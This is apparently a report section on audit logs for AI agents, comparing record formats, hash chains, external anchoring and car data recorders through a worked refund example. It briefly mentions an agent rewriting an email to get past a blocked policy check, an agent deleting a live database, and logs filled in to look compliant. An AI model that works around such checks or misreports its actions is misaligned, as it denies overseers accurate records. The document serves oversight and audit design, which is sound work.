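Sharif added record_phase in August, after programmers who had built software on the first version pointed out that a log entry written after an action can't prove that a check took place beforehand. For high-risk systems under the EU AI Act, the draft therefore requires an entry before any action that moves money or changes an outside system, and a second entry should follow with the result. For agents whose identity an outside authority has confirmed, the draft also recommends that a separate program write the entries,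 such as a gateway that the agent's requests pass through.

The format wouldn't give the refund's auditor enough information, though, because, to protect privacy, it forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log. An entry for the refund would contain the tool's name and a fingerprint of the order number and amount, but a reader couldn't see that the amount was €1,950. In the draft's example, an agent pays £500, and that figure appears only in an optional field for the action's estimated cost. Another optional field can name the policy version that governed the decision, but the entry wouldn't include the policy's limit.

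An auditor can at least use a fingerprint to check a guess about the original content. If the shop had kept dated copies of its policy page, an auditor could calculate the fingerprint of each copy and see which one matched the search tool's response. This works only if the copy is exact, because even an extra space would change the fingerprint. Being able to check guesses also weakens the privacy protection. Someone who knew the order number and the format of the request could have a computer try every amount in cents up to €10,000, a million possibilities, and find the match within seconds.

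The draft offers a spreadsheet version for human review. It puts the details of each action into one column, as JSON.

### Checking a rule from the record

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, start from the verdict an auditor has to reach and work back to what the record must contain. They name five conditions:

- action recoverability: the record shows the actions that matter, in enough detail to reconstruct them;
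- lifecycle coverage: it also shows the steps around them, such as retries and approvals;
- policy checkability: someone can decide from it whether an action complied with a rule;
- responsibility attribution: it identifies who or what was responsible, including any agent that passed the task on;
- evidence integrity: later changes to it are detectable.

One of their examples illustrates the second condition. An agent tries to send an email and a policy check blocks it. The agent rewrites the email, and a person approves the new version. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent passed the check on its first try or was working around it.

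Their analysis of policy checkability is the most useful part for anyone designing a log. Software that tests a rule against a record can return three results: complied, violated or undecidable. If the record has no field for something the rule depends on, the result is always undecidable, however many events the log contains. For example, if refunds above €200 need approval and the shop logs 50,000 refunds in detail but has no field for approvals, an auditor can't tell whether any given refund above €200 broke the rule.

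Nian and colleagues consider adding interpretability as a sixth condition, but conclude that action recoverability largely covers it. That seems wrong for the people who read an agent's log, because a record can contain every necessary field and still make sense only to an engineer, as defendants in the Horizon cases found.

The paper supports its argument with three sets of measurements. A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Nearly two thirds concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The paper uses these findings only as indirect evidence that the projects aren't ready for audits.

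The second set concerns Aegis, a program that checks each tool call against the company's policies before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Aegis also writes a signed record of the decision. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

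The third set tests what an auditor can recover when the logs are missing. A method called implicit execution tracing adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text each agent writes, and an auditor with the key can use it to identify which agent wrote each part. In teams of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. In a harder test, with every agent identifier removed, its agent-level accuracy was only 22% to 24%, though other methods reached at most about 4%. The method can't show whether an action complied with a rule. The researchers built all three tools themselves, and they haven't yet carried out a complete audit of a working system.

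### Grounds, approvals and owners

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes an entry much closer to what the refund's auditor needs. Each event has eight parts: the action the model proposed, the policy check and policy version, any human approval, the command that actually ran, its effects, the sources the agent used, the versions of the agent's code, and any other agent that delegated the task. Recording the proposal and the command separately would help if the model had proposed a refund of €195 and a bug in the scaffold had sent €1,950.

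The proposed formats leave out the model's reasoning text, partly because it varies between models and partly because providers' contracts may forbid customers to log it. The auditor loses little, since a record of the sources is better evidence of what the agent acted on.

The researchers also compared searching a plain log with searching their own format. In a simulated attack, a text search for policy checks returned 79 entries, only one of which was relevant. A search of the structured field returned only that entry. The researchers chose the questions and planted the failures, so an investigator might get worse results with an unfamiliar incident.

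*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) covers decisions that people make before an agent runs. The proposed trail links technical events, such as training or deploying a model, to three kinds of human decision: approvals, waivers of a normal requirement, and attestations, which are formal statements that something is true. It records each decision's owner, the reason for it, the model or system it covers and any conditions.

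This format treats prompts, search indexes and safety policies as versioned items, with a person responsible for each change. An auditor could use it to find out who was responsible for the search index that still contained the old policy page, which no trace of the run would show. The format would record little detail about the refund itself.

| Audit question | Sharif | Bindschaedler and colleagues | Ojewale and colleagues |
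|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Permission | Agent's identity; login method optional | Delegating agent and the scope it granted | Who authorised the deployment |
| 2. Action | Tool name and a fingerprint of its input | Proposed action and actual command | Changes to models and settings |
| 3. Information | Fingerprint of each tool response | Sources, with fingerprints | Versions of data, prompts and indexes |
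| 4. Rule and approval | Policy version and human override, both optional | Policy version, result of the check, approver | Approvals and waivers, with owner and reason |
| 5. Effect | Success or failure | What changed | Rollbacks of a deployment |
| 6. Integrity | Hash chain, optional signatures | Hash chain and external anchoring | Hash chain |

### How a hash chain works

All three formats use a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short code, called its fingerprint, and changing one digit of the text produces a very different fingerprint. These formats use SHA-256, which produces fingerprints of 64 characters. The table shows three entries from the refund, with invented, shortened fingerprints.

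| Entry | Content | Previous entry's fingerprint | This entry's fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:00:03 Agent read refund policy | None | 3fa2 |
| 2 | 14:00:05 Agent requested refund of €1,950 | 3fa2 | 91c7 |
| 3 | 14:00:06 Payment company accepted refund | 91c7 | e05b |

The software calculates each fingerprint from the whole entry, including the fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone later changes €1,950 to €195, an auditor's software will calculate a different fingerprint for entry 2, perhaps b80d, but entry 3 will still contain 91c7. This mismatch shows the auditor that someone has altered the log. Deleting entry 2 or swapping two entries would also leave a mismatch.

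The final entry has less protection because no later entry contains its fingerprint. Bindschaedler and colleagues changed or deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. Checking the chain detected nine of the ten changes and nine of the ten deletions, all except those at the final entry. A person who controls the whole log can also change entry 2, recalculate every fingerprint after it and present a chain with no mismatches.

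A hash chain can't reveal that an entry was never written. In the same three-entry example, if a bug had stopped the software from writing entry 2, the acceptance would have followed entry 1 directly and carried the fingerprint 3fa2, and every fingerprint would have matched. A chain can't reveal a false entry either. If the software had wrongly recorded "limit in force: €2,000", the chain would have protected that error from alteration just as it would a correct figure.

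### Anchoring the log outside the company

To stop a company from rewriting its whole chain, someone outside must hold a fingerprint that the company can't change. The Agent Flight Recorder collects 100 events at a time, combines their fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one remains. It then derives a 32-byte code from that fingerprint and publishes the code on a public blockchain. If an auditor later receives one event and the seven or so fingerprints needed to repeat the calculation, they can check that event against the published code without seeing the other 99.

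Anchoring also catches a company that keeps two versions of a log and shows them to different people. Each version is internally consistent, so the chain alone detected none of the ten such forks in the tests. With anchoring, the software detected all ten, along with every edit, deletion and reordering. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a network built on top of Ethereum, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

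Most companies probably don't need a blockchain. The paper accepts that write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping service may be simpler when both sides already trust the same one. The shop could email each day's final fingerprint to its external auditor at no cost, which would make it very hard to rewrite last month's log without detection.

Anchoring doesn't make a log complete. The designers say their recorder protects the events it receives but can't guarantee that every event reaches it. Most of their tests used simulated agents. They used real agents only to measure speed, in five coding sessions with 38 events in total.

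### A short list of events for automated cars

Regulators already require one kind of autonomous machine to carry a recorder. Under UN Regulation 157, a car with automated lane keeping, which drives itself within its lane, must have a Data Storage System for Automated Driving. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, compare it to a black box that stores time-stamped flags showing, for example, who was in control, whether the car began an emergency manoeuvre and whether it asked the driver to take over.

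An investigator could read such a list without an engineer. From the entries "14:00:03, takeover requested; 14:00:09, driver in control", they could tell who was driving at 14:00:05. Showing when the system was in control is one of the recorder's main purposes, and the UN working party agreed that its use in liability cases is secondary, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that collects vehicle regulations. At the same meeting, the working party discussed whether one event should be defined as aborting a lane change "procedure" or a lane change "manoeuvre". If two manufacturers read the word differently, an investigator couldn't compare their records.

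The regulation also allows automated driving to be switched on only if the recorder is working, according to the copy on Lexploria, a legal research site. The approval form in *UN Regulation No. 157*, from UNECE, the UN commission that administers these rules, includes an entry on whether officials have verified the documents on retrieving the data and protecting it against manipulation.

Newer rules call for more than flags. In June, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The draft required a recorder (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* combines a list of events with continuous measurements around a trigger such as a collision. An April proposal would require images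 from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after it (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Agents' logs could follow the same pattern, with a short list of events that always produce a readable record and preserve the detailed trace around each event.

### The refund in three layers

The design below combines these proposals with the report's earlier cases, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It has three layers, linked by a shared record number: an account for a lay reader, a decision record for an auditor, and the trace. Suppose the shop's current refund policy is version 7, with a limit of €200, but the agent's search returned version 6, which the shop had withdrawn in January.

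The first layer is one paragraph.

> On 12 February 2026 at 14:00, the shop's refund agent refunded €1,950 for order 48213. The shop's rules let the agent refund up to €200 without approval, and the approval system contains no approval for this refund. The agent had read an old version of the rules, which gave the limit as €2,000. The payment company accepted the refund. The shop can ask for the money back until 14:00 on 13 February (record D-1043).

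Software fills in this paragraph from the decision record using a fixed template, much as Fabbri and LeFevre's software explained accesses to hospital records. A language model might write more fluently, but it might also change "no approval" to "approval pending". The customer could receive a shorter version that names the organisation responsible and gives a way to dispute the decision.

The decision record is the second layer.

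| Field | Entry for the refund | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | On behalf of the shop, at the request of the customer for order 48213; key "refund-agent", valid for refunds only | Access-control system |
| Action | Refund €1,950 to the original card | Payment gateway |
| Grounds | Refund policy, version 6: limit €2,000; link to stored copy | Search tool |
| Rule in force | Refund policy, version 7: limit €200 without approval | Policy register |
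| Approval | Searched at 14:00:05; none found | Approval system |
| Comparison | Amount exceeds limit in force; agent read a different version | Checking software |
| Effect | Payment P-77120 accepted at 14:00:06; amount paid on order changed from €1,950 to €0 | Payment company and order system |
| Reversibility | Recall possible until 13 February, 14:00; not yet requested | Payment company |
| Links | Trace 7f3a; payment P-77120 | Payment gateway |

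The payment gateway is a program the shop puts between the agent and the payment company. The policy register is a dated list of the shop's rules, similar to the old manuals that brokers must keep. The agent writes none of these fields. The approval field gives the result of a search, so a reader can tell "nobody approved this" from "the software doesn't record approvals".

The third layer is the trace with content capture on, shortened here to the steps that matter.

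```
trace 7f3a   record D-1043   written by: scaffold

14:00:03.4  execute_tool search_policy
            result: "refund-policy", version 6
            "Refunds of up to €2,000 need no approval."

14:00:03.7  chat
            input includes the page above

14:00:05.8  execute_tool issue_refund
            arguments: {"order": "48213", "amount": 1950,
                        "currency": "EUR"}
            result: accepted, payment P-77120
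```

The trace contains only the €2,000 limit. The decision record shows the error, because the grounds and the rule in force give different limits and the amount falls between them. An auditor can see this without opening the trace, then use the trace to confirm that the page contained the €2,000 limit.

The record would also have exposed the problem before it cost any money. If the agent had read version 6 the week before and refunded €15, either policy would have allowed the amount, but the comparison field would still have shown that the agent used the wrong version. Someone who searched for such mismatches every day could have removed the old page before the €1,950 request arrived.

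Other causes would leave different records.

| Cause | Version the agent read | Approval system | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated page | 6 | No approval | The page gives €2,000 |
| Model misread the current page | 7 | No approval | The page gives €200, and the agent pays anyway |
| Scaffold lost the approval request | 7 | No approval and no request | The agent asks for approval before it pays |

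Software that makes this comparison before the payment goes through should stop the payment, and Aegis shows that such a check takes only milliseconds. But companies often run new checks in record-only mode so that a mistake in the check doesn't block real customers. A check can also use the wrong limit. The record is useful even when the shop blocks the payment, because the customer may ask why.

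### Which parts have been tested

The tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues support the hash chain and the anchoring. Nian and colleagues measured how long it takes to check and record an action before it runs. Shah and Kathrotia's results support recording grounds and approvals, although software read the records and the researchers had planted the faults.

There is less evidence for the parts that people would read. Fabbri and LeFevre didn't test their explanations on patients, and Ojewale and colleagues left it to future studies to examine how auditors and regulators would use their trail. No one has tested the reversibility field or a system that draws one decision record from seven or eight sources. The multi-source system is probably the most likely of these to fail in practice, since each source can be late, unavailable or wrong.

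### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Storage is the smaller part of the cost. If a decision record takes 2 kilobytes and the shop issues 1,000 refunds a day, the records fill less than a gigabyte a year. Sharif estimates 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year for an agent that produces 10,000 entries a day. Captured text takes far more space, but in a run with many steps, most of it is repeated. For a run of 200 steps, software that stores each piece of text once and refers to it by its fingerprint would need about 1% of the space.

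Connecting the systems is the larger burden. Somebody has to keep the policy register up to date, make the search tool report versions, and repair the links when a supplier changes its software. A small shop might reasonably do this only for refunds.

Privacy is a stronger objection, because the design keeps text that Sharif's format deliberately excludes. As a compromise, the Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each event with a separate key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive three keys and read nothing else. The protection depends on cooperation, since a court that obtained the key for a whole batch could open every event in it. If a customer asks for deletion, destroying the keys makes the text unreadable, although the designers don't claim this satisfies data-protection law everywhere.

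Sharif replaces each deleted entry with a "tombstone", which keeps the entry's identifier, time and fingerprint and gives the reason for the deletion. Readers can then see that an entry is missing, but not whether it contained a customer's address or an embarrassing payment. An auditor should therefore ask who is allowed to create tombstones and check how many there are.

Companies may also want to keep their fraud rules or prompts secret. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that one company give another a signed reference to a record, with a few non-sensitive fields and fingerprints, and keep the record itself. The reference shows that the record exists and hasn't changed, but an auditor deciding whether a refund broke a rule needs to read the rule. The shop could show its external auditor the full text under a confidentiality agreement and give everyone else only the version number.

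### Legal exposure and records written to look compliant

A careful company gains more from the decision record than it loses. Its lawyers may dislike a file with "Approval: none found" next to a €1,950 refund, since an opponent in court would certainly quote it. But the payment company's ledger already proves that the refund happened, and without the decision record the shop would find it hard to show that an old web page had caused it.

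A careless company may not adopt a voluntary record format, and it would be rational for such a company to keep as few records as possible. The companies that most need these formats will therefore tend not to use them. The rule for automated cars avoids this problem by making the recorder a condition of use. A payment company could similarly refuse refunds from agents unless a decision record exists, though an outage in the record system would then stop all of those refunds.

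Once a record is compulsory, some companies will fill in the fields without caring whether they mean anything. Several fields in Sharif's format would make this easy. The example payment has a confidence of 0.97, a risk score of 0.12 and two "alternatives considered". A model can produce such values for any decision, and an auditor has no way to check them. The software that validates a log can't check whether record_phase is true either, so the chain would still be intact if a program wrote "pre_execution" a minute after the payment.

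The EU AI Act requires face-recognition systems to log the database they searched. The draft's table of legal requirements matches this one with the agent's identifier, its version and the name of its model, so a company could fill in all three fields without recording which database it used.

Having a separate program write the entries helps, but less than the draft suggests, because the company that runs the agent usually runs the gateway too. Even if the recorder has no incentive to leave anything out, as the draft argues, that company may have a strong one. Auditors should test the record against something the company doesn't control. They could request a €250 test refund without approval and check that the decision record shows it as a breach, then compare a month of decision records with the payment company's ledger.

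### Deciding in advance which actions matter

The shop can easily see that a refund deserves a decision record. PocketOS would have had more trouble seeing that the deletion of its live database needed one, because nobody there expected an agent working on a test system to do that. A car's recorder can use a short fixed list because an automated driving system has only a few states, such as on, off and waiting for the driver, but there is no comparable list for an agent that can run any command on a computer.

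Sharif's rule for high-risk systems covers any action that changes an outside system, moves money or passes work to another agent. It would have covered the deletion, but it would also require an entry whenever an agent saved a draft or updated a calendar. A reviewer with thousands of those entries would soon stop reading them.

The shop can choose which actions need a decision record more easily by looking at the systems that can do harm than by predicting what the agent will do. It could require a record whenever software moves money, deletes live data, sends a message outside the company or changes someone's permissions, and the system that carries out the action would request the record. Railway's servers could identify volumeDelete as a command that destroys a volume, whichever agent sent it and whatever task the agent was working on.

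Even a good list misses harm that builds up from small actions. An agent that issued fifty refunds of €195 in an afternoon would stay below the limit every time, and every decision record would show an allowed payment. Someone has to check totals across the records as well as look for individual breaches. The shop should also keep the full trace of every run for perhaps ninety days, even if the run produced no decision record. If a customer complains after six weeks about something that wasn't on the list, an investigator will still have the trace.
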